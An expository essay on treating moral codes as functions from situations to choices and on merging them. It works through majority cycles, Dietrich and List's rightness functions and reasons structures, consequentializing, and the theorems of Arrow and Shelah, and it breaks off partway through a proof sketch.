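# Morality as a function from situations to choices, and the problem of merging many such functions into one

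## What it means to treat a moral code as a function

Philosophers and economists sometimes model a person's ethics as a mathematical function, which takes an input and returns an output. The input is a situation in which the person has to choose, and the output is the choice their ethics selects. Suppose one person thinks promises are binding even when breaking them would do a little more good, and another is a utilitarian. In many situations, the first person's function returns "keep the promise" and the utilitarian's returns "break it". As far as conduct is concerned, they disagree about promises only in the situations where the two outputs differ.

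Treating a moral code as a function leaves out the reasons for its verdicts. Dietrich and List (2017) point out in *What Matters and How it Matters* that a moral theory normally includes an explanation of its verdicts. Two theories can agree on every verdict but differ about the reasons, and in this model they are the same function.

Treating a moral code as a function makes an old problem more precise. People with different ethics often have to act as one body. A hospital board needs one policy for its ventilators, for example, and a parliament needs one criminal code. If the members' moral functions differ, the problem is whether a single function could serve for all of them, and whether it would be as coherent as the originals. The same problem arises for the functions the members would have after learning and reflecting more. Replacing their current functions with these is called extrapolation.

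Merging many moral codes into one is a problem in social choice theory. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as a cluster of models and results about how individual votes, preferences or judgments combine into collective ones. Most of that work concerns elections and economic welfare. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, found that social choice theorists had done little work on combining moral preferences, and that philosophers who study the nature of moral facts had not discussed the problem at length.

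### The terms, in words and in symbols

A situation is a circumstance in which an agent must choose, and an option is one of the things the agent can choose. Whoever builds the model decides how much the description of a situation includes. Adler defines a situation as a set of alternatives, which may be acts, institutions or whole possible worlds. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) also includes the agent who faces the alternatives, so two people facing the same alternatives are in different situations. A moral code may say that parents owe more to their own children than to other people's children. Such a code needs Brown's definition, because the right choice depends on who is choosing.

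A moral function assigns to each situation the option that an agent's ethics selects, or the set of permissible options if it leaves more than one open. A partial function gives an answer in some situations but not others. A profile lists one moral function for each member of a group, and an aggregation rule turns every admissible profile into one group function. A consistency condition specifies which patterns of choice across situations can belong to one coherent moral function.

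Let S be the set of situations, X the set of all options, and X(s) the set of options available in situation s. Member i has a function fᵢ from S to X, with fᵢ(s) always in X(s). A group of n members has the profile (f₁, …, fₙ). An aggregation rule F takes that profile and returns a single function f = F(f₁, …, fₙ), also from S to X. A consistency condition defines a set C of admissible functions. The question of whether coherent moral functions merge into a coherent one is then whether F(f₁, …, fₙ) is in C whenever f₁, …, fₙ all are.

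### Three people and three groups

A flood has cut off three groups of people, A, B and C. The rescue boat will be able to reach only two groups and have time to save only one. Nina, Omar and Pia must tell the crew in advance whom to save, without knowing which two groups will be in reach, so they have three situations to settle, one for each possible pair. Each of them ranks the groups and picks the higher-ranked of the two in reach. Nina goes by the number of people and ranks the groups A-B-C, with A first. Omar goes by how young the people are and ranks them B-C-A. Pia goes by who is in the most immediate danger and ranks them C-A-B.

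| Groups in reach | Nina (A-B-C) | Omar (B-C-A) | Pia (C-A-B) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | C | B |
| A and C | A | C | C | C |

The majority saves A rather than B, B rather than C, and C rather than A. No single ranking produces this cycle, because a person who holds a ranking saves its top group in both of the situations where the boat can reach it, whereas the majority saves each group only once. Three situations with two options each allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions. The six possible rankings produce six of them, and the other two are the cycle in the table and its reverse.

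The pattern goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and List sets it out with the same three rankings. Suppose the water drops and the boat can reach all three groups but still save only one. Any choice then goes against a majority. If the crew saves A, Omar and Pia would both have saved C instead. If it saves C, Nina and Omar would have saved B, and if it saves B, Nina and Pia would have saved A. Comparing the groups two at a time does not help, because the result depends on the order, and the group left out of the first comparison always wins. If the first comparison is between A and B, A wins but then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins but then loses to A, and if it is between A and C, C wins but then loses to B.

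Only twelve of the 216 profiles that three people can form from the six rankings give a majority cycle. Had Pia ranked the groups C-B-A, the majority would have saved B rather than A, B rather than C and C rather than A, which is Omar's ranking. Adler mentions a more general way to avoid cycles. Majority vote among an odd number of people never produces one if their rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie along one line and each person has a favourite and ranks the options on either side lower the further they are from it. Voters' rankings sometimes fit this pattern on a question such as the level of a tax. It is harder to see what would guarantee it for head counts, youth and danger, and an aggregation rule has to deal with every admissible profile, including the twelve that give cycles.

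### Where the trouble comes from

In each row of the table, two of the three people wanted the winning group saved, so the cycle doesn't come from a fault in any single majority vote.

If a moral function need not come from a ranking, and any pattern of choices counts as one, then the majority column is also a moral function. It specifies what the crew should do in each of the three situations, and nobody has grounds to call it incoherent. The same holds in general. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, defines a majority as more than half of the members and a plurality as more members than support any other decision. In each situation, the group can take the option with a majority or, failing that, a plurality, and break ties by a fixed rule. The result is always one of the options available in that situation, so the results together form a function from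 situations to options, and any such function counts as a moral function under this definition.

The outcome may still be poor, but it cannot be inadmissible. For example, when the boat can reach all three groups, Nina, Omar and Pia each name a different group, and the tie-break alone determines the outcome.

Merging by vote can lead to inconsistency only when some condition links one situation to another. Requiring a ranking is one such condition, because anyone who saves A rather than B, and B rather than C, must then also save A rather than C. Majority and plurality vote are situation-by-situation rules, meaning that the group's choice in a situation depends only on the members' choices in that situation. The votes on A against B don't affect the result for A against C, so the results are consistent only if the members' views happen to make them so.

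How tightly a moral code should link its verdicts across situations is partly a moral question. Brown discusses a condition called Dominance: if x and y are both available in two situations, and x is right and y is wrong in one of them, then y cannot be right in the other. This seemingly harmless condition rules out an invented theory that Brown uses to test it, on which an option is right if it contains at least 0.8 times as much total well-being as every alternative. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80, and the options worth 100 and 80 are both right, which violates Dominance.

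Brown concludes that nobody can recast such a theory as an instruction to maximize the good, but this does not show that the theory is incoherent. Someone who thinks a choice need only be good enough to be moral will consider Dominance too strict, and won't be troubled if a merged function violates it. Inconsistency in a group function is an objection only for people who accept the condition it violates.

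Links between situations need not involve rankings. Slavkovik describes early work on lists of yes-or-no answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, in which only some lists are allowed. Suppose the third answer must be yes exactly when the first two are both yes. Three people answer (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1), all of which obey the rule. The majority on each question gives (1,1,0), which breaks it. Such a link can come from logic or from outside it. List (2013), in *Notes to Social Choice Theory*, allows consistency to be relative to a side constraint such as a legal doctrine. List (2026), in *Collective Intelligence through Aggregation*, considers groups that judge variables with many possible values as well as yes-or-no questions.

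A group's ranking can stay consistent by leaving some pairs of options unranked. Under Adler's Unanimity Rule, one option is at least as good as another for the group only if every member thinks so. This never produces a cycle, because it keeps only what the members' rankings have in common. But in the flood example the members disagree about every pair of groups, so the rule produces no ranking, and a crew with a boat in the water needs an answer. Adler grants that a critic could say the rule makes options incomparable too readily, given how much people disagree.

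### Moral views and interests

A group might merge its members' interests or their moral views, and the two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic so far is the same for both. Suppose Nina lives in the part of town where group C will be stranded. Her own interest ranks C first, but her moral view, which goes by the number of people, still ranks C last. A procedure that merges interests could therefore send the boat to a different place than one that merges moral views.

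Adler argues that preferences bearing on a person's well-being should count only if they are informed, rational and self-interested, while moral preferences should count only if they are informed, rational and impartial. A voting rule accepts any ranking, whatever the voter's motive. Merging interests presupposes the moral view that an outcome is better if it leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. Somebody who rejects that view has no reason to accept the result as a fair treatment of their ethics. Merging moral views takes the rival views as inputs, including those that give weight to things other than well-being.

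Merging interests also differs from merging moral views in the information available, because people compare interests by size all the time. In one of Adler's examples, getting rid of Ron's chronic headaches would improve his life more than a larger television would. Stanley, who is healthy, employed and loved, is better off than Xavier, who is poor, depressed and alone. A merger of interests can therefore weigh a large loss for one person against a small gain for another. Adler finds nothing comparable for moral views: "Talk of moral satisfaction is no part of ordinary moral discourse." It would be odd to say that a law on factory farming leaves Phyllis, who believes in animal rights, morally better off than Francine, who does not. If Adler is right, nobody can break the tie over the flood by asking which of the three rescuers has the most at stake morally.

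The argument rests on how people talk, and Adler offers it only as a first suggestion. It also seems to go a little too far. Adler holds that one thing can be morally better or worse than another, but that there are no degrees of better and worse. Yet people do say that torture is far worse than a broken promise. Ordinary speech has no common scale for comparing Omar's "far worse" with Pia's, and any proposal to average moral views has to supply one.

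The purpose of the merger also matters. Adler is concerned with theories in which moral facts consist in what a community of idealized advisors would prefer. In these theories, every advisor counts equally and a unanimous verdict cannot be wrong. If moral facts are instead independent of anyone's preferences, the members' views are only evidence about those facts, some members may deserve more weight than others, and the whole group can be wrong. People who only need a common policy don't have to settle whether moral facts depend on preferences.

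The same questions then apply to any proposal to merge moral functions. What counts as a situation, and what counts as an option? Which patterns of choice count as consistent, and why? How are the members' functions combined into one? Does the result break the consistency condition, give no answer where the group needs one, leave every choice to a single member, or depend on quantities that nobody knows how to measure? Extrapolation adds another difficulty, because nobody has yet observed the functions to be merged.

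## Dietrich and List's account of a moral theory as a function

Nina's, Omar's and Pia's functions each return one group to save, without the reasons for the choice. Dietrich and List use a more general function, which can return several permissible options or none, and add a second structure that holds the reasons. Their 2017 paper deals with one moral theory at a time, and their theorems about groups appear in other work. The paper is still relevant to merging, because anyone who wants to merge moral functions has to decide what makes one coherent. The paper describes sensible moral codes that fail the usual test of coherence.

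### Rightness functions

Dietrich and List call a situation a context. They write 𝒦 for the set of all contexts, K for a single context and [K] for the options available in it. A rightness function R assigns to each K a subset of [K], written R(K), which contains the permissible options. When R(K) is the whole of [K], the agent may choose any available option. When R(K) has one member, the agent has to choose it. The function records a theory's deontic content, meaning all of its verdicts about what people may do.

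R(K) can also be empty, which means that every available option is wrong and the agent faces a moral dilemma. The choice functions of standard decision theory always select at least one option, but Dietrich and List drop that requirement because some moral theories contain dilemmas. For example, a theory might permit an act only if it violates nobody's rights. Under that theory, someone who has promised the same evening to two people, each with a right to it, can do nothing permissible. When R(K) is empty, the agent knows that no option is permissible, whereas when R is a partial function that is undefined at K, the agent doesn't know whether an option is permissible.

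A rightness function sorts options into permissible and impermissible, so it does not distinguish acts beyond the call of duty from other permissible acts. Dietrich and List mostly set these "supererogatory" acts aside, but they sketch a way to add them. A second function H picks out, from the permissible options R(K), the options H(K) that a saint or hero would choose. An option is supererogatory when it belongs to H(K) and H(K) is smaller than R(K). For example, if a passer-by at a burning house may either call the fire brigade or go in, and a hero would go in, then going in is supererogatory. If only one act is permissible, the hero chooses it too, so nothing is supererogatory.

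The description of K can include the agent, as in Brown, and also the time, the history and the local customs. Dietrich and List advise putting such facts into the situation rather than the options. The same option can then appear in more than one situation, so we can ask whether an option that is permissible in one is still permissible in another. Consistency conditions depend on such comparisons.

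### Sen's cake

The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in which the answer to that question is no. A host offers a guest a plate with a big, a medium and a small slice of cake. Politeness forbids taking the biggest, so the guest may take the medium slice or the small one. If the plate holds only the medium and the small slice, the medium one is the biggest, and the guest may take only the small one.

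Write b, m and s for the slices, K₁ for the situation with all three and K₂ for the one with two. The verdicts are R(K₁) = {m, s} and R(K₂) = {s}. A relation ≽ ("at least as good as") represents a rightness function if the permissible options are always the ones that are at least as good as everything available:

R(K) = {x ∈ [K] : x ≽ y for all y ∈ [K]}.

Suppose some relation yields both verdicts about the cake. Since m is permissible in K₁, it is at least as good as everything on that plate, so m ≽ m and m ≽ s. Only m and s are available in K₂, so the formula makes m permissible there too. But R(K₂) contains only s, so no such relation exists.

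The proof never assumes that the relation is transitive, so even a circular relation cannot represent the polite guest's choices. In the flood, by contrast, a circular relation (A over B, B over C, C over A) does represent the majority's choices when the boat can reach only two groups. The guest also violates the Dominance condition that Brown discusses, though few people would call the guest incoherent. The violation occurs because s is right and m is wrong in K₂, yet m is right in K₁.

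Dietrich and List adapt a theorem by Marcel Richter, which shows that a relation can represent R if and only if R meets a certain condition in every situation K. The condition is that an option x available in K must be right in K if, for each option y available in K, there is some situation in which x is right while y is available. The medium slice violates this condition in K₂. Since m is right in K₁, where both m and s are available, m would also have to be right in K₂, but it is not.

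### Rewriting a theory as "choose the best consequence"

The cake example matters to a long debate about consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act is right when no alternative has a better outcome. Many philosophers reject utilitarianism, its best-known member, because it would permit killing an innocent person for a slight gain in total happiness. Some of them think that a better ranking of outcomes would solve this problem. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) bases the ranking on whatever considerations a rival theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right. If the rival forbids breaking promises, an outcome with a broken promise ranks low. Portmore argues that this method works for every plausible theory.

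Baumann (2025), in *Going Algorithmic*, divides the procedure into two steps. First, the outcome of an act has to include the act itself, so that "I have lied" is part of the outcome of my lying. Second, the ranking has to differ from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates why with a case in which common sense forbids Abe to break a promise even if this would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. On a single shared ranking, two broken promises are worse than one, so Abe ought to break his. Giving Abe's promise extra weight does not fix this, because Bert would then have to break his own promise whenever that helped Abe keep his. So Abe gets a ranking on which his own broken promise is worse than two broken by others, and Bert and Carl each get a corresponding one.

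Some people do this to keep what they find attractive in consequentialism without the verdicts of utilitarianism. Others have a practical use for the result. Seth Lazar, for example, rewrites his own non-consequentialist theory as a ranking so that he can apply decision theory to choices under uncertainty. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks the question of whether anyone should rewrite a theory this way is more important than whether it is possible.

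Philosophers still dispute whether every moral theory can be recast as a ranking of outcomes, a procedure Jamie Dreier named "consequentializing". Brown argues that no ranking can produce a dilemma in which every option is wrong. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway. Martin Peterson accepts the dilemmas and uses a cyclic ranking, in which every outcome has a better alternative and so every act is wrong. His "better than" relation is therefore not transitive. In *Consequentializing moral dilemmas*, Suikkanen (2020) finds at least five ways to build consequentialist equivalents of theories with dilemmas.

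None of these replies deals with the cake, where no relation over the slices reproduces the verdicts. The obvious response is to describe the options more fully, and Dietrich and List prove that this always works if the description goes far enough, but they think the success is worthless. We can replace each slice with a pair consisting of the slice and the whole situation, which gives five options: (b, K₁), (m, K₁), (s, K₁), (m, K₂) and (s, K₂). Each is available in exactly one situation, so in each situation we can rank the permissible options equally and above the rest. In K₁, the pairs with m and s tie above the pair with b. In K₂, the pair with s ranks above the pair with m. This removes the contradiction because (m, K₁) and (m, K₂) are different options, but the ranking only restates the list of verdicts, so nobody could use it to work out what a guest may take from a plate of four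 slices.

The same trick would make the majority's preferences in the flood look consistent. "Saving A when B is the other group in reach" and "saving A when C is the other group in reach" would be two different options, so the circle would become three unconnected preferences. Dominance could never fail either, since it applies only when the same two options are available in two situations. Describing options this fully makes every merged function trivially consistent.

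A more modest redescription would distinguish "the medium slice, when it is the biggest on offer" from "the medium slice, when it is not". One could then rank every slice that is not the biggest above every slice that is. This ranking also applies to a plate of four slices, so it isn't trivial. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, holds that a realistic model needs roughly this kind of description, covering everything the agent cares about, including politeness. Dietrich and List prefer to leave the description of the slice unchanged and record its politeness separately, as a property it has in one situation and lacks in another.

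### Adding the reasons

Their model of reasons starts from properties, which an option has or lacks in a given situation. If the options are meals, "vegetarian" depends only on the meal, so it is an option property. "The menu offers at least two dishes" depends only on the situation, so it is a context property. "The most calorific dish on the menu" depends on both, and Dietrich and List call it relational.

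A reasons structure has two parts. The relevance function N assigns to each situation K the set N(K) of properties that matter morally there. The weighing relation, written ⊵, compares sets of properties: S ⊵ S′ means that S is at least as weighty as S′. For an option x in K, let N(x, K) be the set of properties in N(K) that x actually has. The structure then yields a rightness function:

R(K) = {x ∈ [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for all y ∈ [K]}.

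In other words, an option is permissible when its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every available option. In the cake example, if the only relevant property is "not the biggest slice" and having it outweighs lacking it, then the medium and small slices are both permissible when there are three, but only the small one is when there are two, because the medium slice is then the biggest. The formula therefore gives both of Sen's verdicts.

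Dietrich and List apply the model to three theories about how to distribute welfare. Utilitarianism selects the distribution with the highest total. Entitlement satisfaction selects the one that gives the most people at least what they have a right to. Satisficing utilitarianism is the 0.8 rule that Brown used to test Dominance. Suppose a planner can give three people welfare levels of (80, 10, 10), (30, 30, 30) or (35, 35, 5), and each of them has a right to 30.

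| Theory | Relevant property | p = (80, 10, 10) | q = (30, 30, 30) | r = (35, 35, 5) | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Total welfare | 100 | 90 | 75 | p |
| Entitlement satisfaction | Each person's entitlement met | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | q |
| Satisficing utilitarianism | At least 0.8 times every alternative | Yes | Yes | No | p and q |

In this model, a theory is consequentialist if only option properties matter. Utilitarianism is consequentialist because p's total is 100 regardless of the other options or people's rights. Entitlement satisfaction is not, because it depends on who has a right to what. If the three people had rights to 80, 10 and 10, p would meet all three entitlements, q two and r one, so p would replace q as the right choice even though the distributions had not changed. The property used for satisficing utilitarianism depends on the alternatives.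 Without p, the highest total is 90 and the threshold falls to 72, so r becomes permissible.

The examples also illustrate other distinctions in the paper. All three theories are universalist, since the same properties matter in every situation, and agent-neutral, since it makes no difference who the planner is. Utilitarianism and satisficing utilitarianism are monistic, because they judge an option by a single property. Entitlement satisfaction is pluralistic, because q has three relevant properties, one for each person. It is also atomistic, meaning that each property counts for the same amount whatever other properties accompany it. On a holistic theory, a property that favours an act in one combination can count against it in another. For example, an act's illegality is usually a reason to avoid it but may be a reason to do it in protest.

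### Parents, cycles and incomparable values

Theories that refer to the agent make it harder for a group to merge its members' functions. Dietrich and List describe a theory on which parents should promote every child's welfare but give their own child's double weight. Suppose Alf is Alfie's father and Bert is Bertie's. One option gives Alfie 10 and Bertie 4, and another gives Alfie 4 and Bertie 10. Alf scores them 2 × 10 + 4 = 24 and 2 × 4 + 10 = 18, so he has to choose the first. Bert's scores are the reverse, so he has to choose the second. If the situation includes the agent's identity, Alf and Bert have the same moral function and there is nothing to merge. If it doesn't, their functions conflict and a vote between them ends in a tie. So the amount of moral disagreement in a group depends partly on how the modeller describes situations.

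The model can also make sense of a cycle in one person's judgments. In an example inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin, the options are curing one young person of a terminal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion from a very slight one. Dietrich and List assign these options total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. Many people would choose the 10,000 over the one, and the billions over the 10,000, because total welfare is higher. But they would save the one over the billions, because letting someone die to spare others a very slight impairment seems disrespectful.

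These judgments form the same circle as the majority in the flood. Dietrich and List explain them by adding a relational property, "disrespectful", which helping the billions has only when curing the one is also possible. The weighing relation ranks every option without this property above every option with it, and otherwise ranks by total welfare. This relation is transitive and yields all three judgments. When all three options are available, it selects saving the 10,000. The circle arises because the options' properties change while the standard of comparison stays the same. No one has offered such an explanation for the circle in the flood, which comes from counting the votes of three people who consider different things.

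If a weighing relation runs in a circle, the verdicts depend on how the model turns comparisons into permissions. Suppose the boat can reach all three groups, and the crew adopts the majority's comparisons as its weighing relation. Under the formula above, a permissible option must match or beat every rival. No group does, so R(K) is empty and the crew faces a dilemma in which every choice is wrong. Dietrich and List discuss two alternatives, one of which permits every option that nothing strictly beats. That rule also permits nothing here. The other permits the options that match or beat the largest number of options. Each group beats one other and ties with itself, so all three are permissible.

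The choice of formula matters just as much when some options are incomparable. Adler's Unanimity Rule left all the groups unranked, so saving any one of them is wrong under the main formula but right under the rule that permits any unbeaten option. Dietrich and List think the second rule can be more faithful to theories on which some values are incommensurable and the agent may choose freely among them.

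### Which properties may count

Dietrich and List prove that a reasons structure can represent any rightness function that meets a condition like Richter's, but stated for sets of properties instead of options. How restrictive the condition is depends on which properties the modeller admits as candidates. If the modeller admits "being option x in situation K" as a property, every conceivable rightness function has a reasons structure, including one on which lying is permissible only on Tuesdays. So the triviality that Dietrich and List found in redescribing options can also arise from the choice of properties. They accept this, and say that the existence of a reasons structure is informative only if one has first decided which properties are plausible candidates.

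Schwarz criticises the same weakness. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A structure that treats the colour of the cup as the only relevant property predicts the preference correctly, although colour is not part of the person's reason. Schwarz finds no informative account in Dietrich and List's work of what makes a property relevant. They could define the relevant properties as the person's reasons, but then they could not also use relevant properties to explain what a reason is.

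His other objection concerns the word "reason." Suppose a man carries an umbrella because it is raining. He cares about staying dry, and the rain is a reason only because it makes the umbrella a means to that aim. Schwarz concludes that the model covers what ultimately matters to someone but leaves out the facts that show how to get it. The criticism is fair, but it is a bigger problem for a general theory of reasons than for the classification of moral theories, which depends on what ultimately matters.

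### The same verdicts for different reasons

A rightness function often has more than one reasons structure, even when the admissible properties are fixed. Ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own welfare, is an example. In one version, the relevant property changes with the agent, so Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Ben's matters when Ben chooses. In another, the same property, "the agent's own welfare", matters for everybody. Both versions give the same verdicts, but Dietrich and List classify the first as relativist and consequentialist, and the second as universalist and non-consequentialist. They prove that every relativist theory in their framework has a universalist counterpart with the same verdicts, though the counterpart may need relational properties.

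Dietrich and List overlook that satisficing utilitarianism also has two structures. They list it among the theories that need context-related properties. But total welfare can be the only relevant property if we let a total w weigh at least as much as w′ whenever w ≥ 0.8w′. As long as totals are not negative, this permits exactly the same options as the satisficing rule. Total welfare is an option property, so this version is consequentialist by Dietrich and List's own definition. The weighing relation is not transitive, since 64 weighs at least as much as 80, and 80 at least as much as 100, but 64 doesn't weigh as much as 100. Brown's conclusion still holds, because he was asking for a ranking of outcomes in the ordinary sense.

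Dietrich and List call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content. They compare it to W. V. Quine's thesis that rival scientific theories can fit the same observations. Their best-known example is Derek Parfit's claim that the best versions of consequentialism, Kant's ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism agree in their recommendations, like climbers on different sides of one mountain. The general point can hold even if Parfit is wrong about these theories. The rewriting also works in the other direction. Baumann explains that one can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by keeping its verdicts and adding that treating humanity as an end in itself consists in giving everyone's interests equal weight while maximizing the total.

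Dreier thinks such differences matter little. On his view, a theory and its consequentialist counterpart differ only in notation, like the statements that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius and at 212 degrees Fahrenheit. He argues that people have no notion of a good outcome robust enough to be separated from the question of what to choose. If so, calling an outcome "best" adds nothing to the verdict that one should bring it about. The features that lead to the verdict are what matter, whatever philosophers call them.

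Portmore replies that theories with the same verdicts are still different theories if they give different accounts of what makes acts right, and Dietrich and List quote him with approval. They add that the dispute resembles the one between instrumentalists, who want a scientific theory only to fit the observations, and realists, who think at most one of the rival explanations is true. They argue that anyone who thinks moral reasons are important should side against Dreier. This mainly states what one gives up by accepting his view, rather than arguing against it. Baumann remarks that Dietrich and List say relatively little about why the rival explanations are incompatible, and tries to explain why they are.

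Baumann argues that "because" has a direction, unlike equivalence. Suppose an act treats people as ends exactly when it has the best outcome. A Kantian still thinks the act is right because it treats people as ends, and a consequentialist thinks it is right because of its outcome. These are different claims even if they never lead to different acts. Dreier can answer by including the Kantian reason in the outcome, so that an act is wrong because its outcome includes someone's having shown disrespect. Baumann counters with an example from Schroeder about Frances Kamm, who grounds the prohibition on harming people in their inviolability. An act can violate a person, but it cannot make the person any less inviolable, so ranking outcomes with violations low doesn't capture what Kamm means. Baumann grants that none of this refutes Dreier, but thinks it puts the burden of proof on Dreier, especially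 when the two equivalent theories are ordinary utilitarianism and a Kantian theory in its usual vocabulary.

Shyam Nair objects to Dreier's premise about good outcomes, using a case from Frank Jackson. Wonderful things will happen if a man raises both arms. If he raises only the left, the result will be dreadful, and if he raises neither, it will be all right. He can raise both, but he knows that if he raises the left he will not raise the right. Some philosophers think he ought not to raise his left arm, because the result would be dreadful. Others think he ought to, because raising it is part of the best thing he can do. They agree about how good every outcome is but disagree about what he should do, so the notion of a good outcome is separable from the notion of what someone ought to do. The example weakens Dreier's argument but does not settle the dispute, because Dreier's claim is about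 theories that agree in all their verdicts, and these philosophers disagree about one.

If Dreier is wrong, moral realism may face a problem. Baumann's *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* defines realism minimally, as the view that moral claims are true or false and that some of them are true. Baumann has since built a sceptical argument against realism on the finding that the main traditions could agree on every correct verdict and still disagree about why it is correct. The verdicts alone would then give nobody grounds to prefer one explanation to another.

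Shared verdicts are enough for a group that only needs to act together if its members agree in every possible situation, but people can only compare their verdicts on a limited list. Suppose a fourth rescuer, Quinn, ranks the groups A-B-C because A is the nearest and C the furthest away. Quinn and Nina agree in all three situations, so a rule that merges verdicts treats them as two votes for the same view. In the next flood the largest group may be the furthest away, and Quinn and Nina will then disagree. A rule that merged their reasons would take this difference into account beforehand. The possibility of merging reasons belongs with the question of whether people would converge on reflection.

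## Shelah's theorem on merging choice functions

Sen's polite guest seems coherent without following any ranking of the slices. The mathematician Saharon Shelah proved that merging moral functions causes trouble for a very wide range of patterns besides rankings, so the problem shown by the cycle in the flood matters even to people who don't insist that a group have a ranking. His theorem generalizes one about rankings that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950.

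### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's inputs are rankings. Every member ranks all the options, and an aggregation rule turns the profile of rankings into a group choice from each pair of options. Arrow's theorem has four conditions:

- The rule accepts every profile of rankings, however odd (unrestricted domain).
- If every member ranks one option above another, so does the group (the Pareto condition).
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how the members rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
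- The group's choices from pairs always fit together into a ranking.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of members, only a dictatorship meets all four.

Majority vote among an odd number of people meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, as the flood example shows. If members may submit only single-peaked rankings, majority vote meets the last three conditions but no longer accepts every profile. The Borda rule, which scores options by their places in the members' rankings, fails independence. Suppose a first place is worth two points and a second place one. Nina's, Omar's and Pia's rankings (A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B) then give A, B and C three points each. If Omar moves C from second place to last, A has four points and B three. The combined ranking now puts A above B, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

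### Kalai's question

The usual way to explain a person's choices, according to *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002), is to find one ranking by which the person always takes the best available option. Some people choose by a consistent rule that no such ranking can explain. Shelah, in *On the Arrow Property*, mentions a person who always takes the second-best option on the menu and another who always takes the median one. The mathematician Gil Kalai asked whether Arrow's theorem would still hold if the choices of a society's members followed a pattern like these, or any other pattern that treats the options alike and excludes at least one choice function.

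*Learnability and Rationality of Choice* (Kalai 2001) calls a class of choice functions learnable if a modest number of examples is enough to predict the remaining choices with little error. The published version, Kalai (2003), proves that choices based on a ranking of N options are learnable from a number of examples roughly proportional to N. No other class that treats the options alike is easier to learn. Kalai conjectured that the choices of a large society that genuinely aggregates its members' choices are never learnable.

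### What Shelah proved

Shelah considers a finite set X of options and a fixed number k. A menu Y is a set of k options from X and represents a situation. A choice function c picks one option, c(Y), from every menu Y. Let 𝒞 be a non-empty class of choice functions. This class represents a consistency condition, and a function counts as coherent if it belongs to 𝒞.

The class 𝒞 is symmetric if permuting the names of the options in any function in 𝒞 always gives a function in 𝒞. For example, if we swap the names A and B in both the menus and the choices, the resulting function must still be in 𝒞. The functions that choose the second-best option according to some ranking form a symmetric class, because relabelling the options gives a function that chooses the second-best option according to a different ranking.

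An averaging function merges the choice functions of n members menu by menu:

c(Y) = av_Y(c₁(Y), …, c_n(Y)).

If all the members pick a from a menu, the group does too, so av_Y(a, …, a) = a. Whenever c₁, …, c_n are all in 𝒞, the merged function c is in 𝒞 as well. An averaging function is a situation-by-situation rule that turns coherent functions into a coherent function, and it need not involve arithmetic. The rule can differ between menus, so one member could decide every menu that includes option A while a majority decides the rest. It is a dictatorship only if the same member decides every menu.

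Shelah's main theorem concerns symmetric classes of choice functions on menus of size k, where k is at least 7 and at most |X| − 7, and |X| is the number of options. If such a class has any averaging function that is not a dictatorship, then it contains every choice function on those menus.

A class that contains every choice function imposes no consistency condition. So if a symmetric condition excludes any choice function, dictatorship is the only situation-by-situation rule that can guarantee the group meets it. The smallest case the theorem covers has 14 options and 3,432 menus of seven, which allow 7³⁴³² choice functions. Rankings of the 14 options produce about 121 million of these. Even if a condition excluded only one of the 7³⁴³² functions and its relabelled versions, dictatorships would be the only such rules that guarantee the group meets it.

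Here is a smaller example of how a majority vote among functions in a class can produce a function outside it. A host has four cakes and puts out three at a time. Three guests have to agree on one cake for their table. Each would politely take the second-best of the three, but they rank the cakes differently.

| Cakes on offer | First guest (A-B-C-D) | Second guest (A-C-B-D) | Third guest (D-A-B-C) | Majority |
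|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | C | B | B |
| A, B, D | B | B | A | B |
| A, C, D | C | C | A | C |
| B, C, D | C | B | B | B |

In any ranking of four cakes, the second-place cake is the second-best in two of the menus, and the third-place cake is the second-best in the other two. Anyone who always takes the second-best therefore chooses each of these cakes twice. The majority chooses B three times and C once, so it is not always taking the second-best under any ranking.

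Shelah's version requires more than four options, so it doesn't cover the four cakes, but Nikolai Poliakov lowered the limits in *On the Arrow property for symmetric classes of choice functions*. (Later papers spell the name Polyakov.) The result holds for menus of three or more options from a set of at least five. Poliakov also lists every exception among the smaller cases, and the cakes are not on the list, so the result covers them. Polyakov (2022) credits the full proof to a 2016 doctoral thesis.

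Both versions also assume that the group's choice is an option that at least one member picked. This assumption matters only for rules that vary from menu to menu, because it follows from the other conditions when the rule is the same in every menu. Suppose a fixed rule returned an option b that nobody had picked. We could then replace b on the menu with an option from outside it. The members could still make the same picks, so the rule would have to return b again, although b is no longer available. Poliakov leaves open whether unanimity alone is enough when the rule varies. This has some practical importance because groups often settle on a compromise that is nobody's first choice. For example, three members of a hospital board might want to allocate a ventilator by age, by need and by order of arrival, respectively, but all accept a lottery.

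### How the proof works

Shelah's proof changes a choice function one menu at a time. Given a function c in the class, a menu Y and an option a in Y that c does not choose, the aim is to find a function in the class that chooses a from Y and agrees with c on every other menu. If this is always possible, a series of such changes can turn c into any other choice function without leaving the class, so the class contains every choice function.

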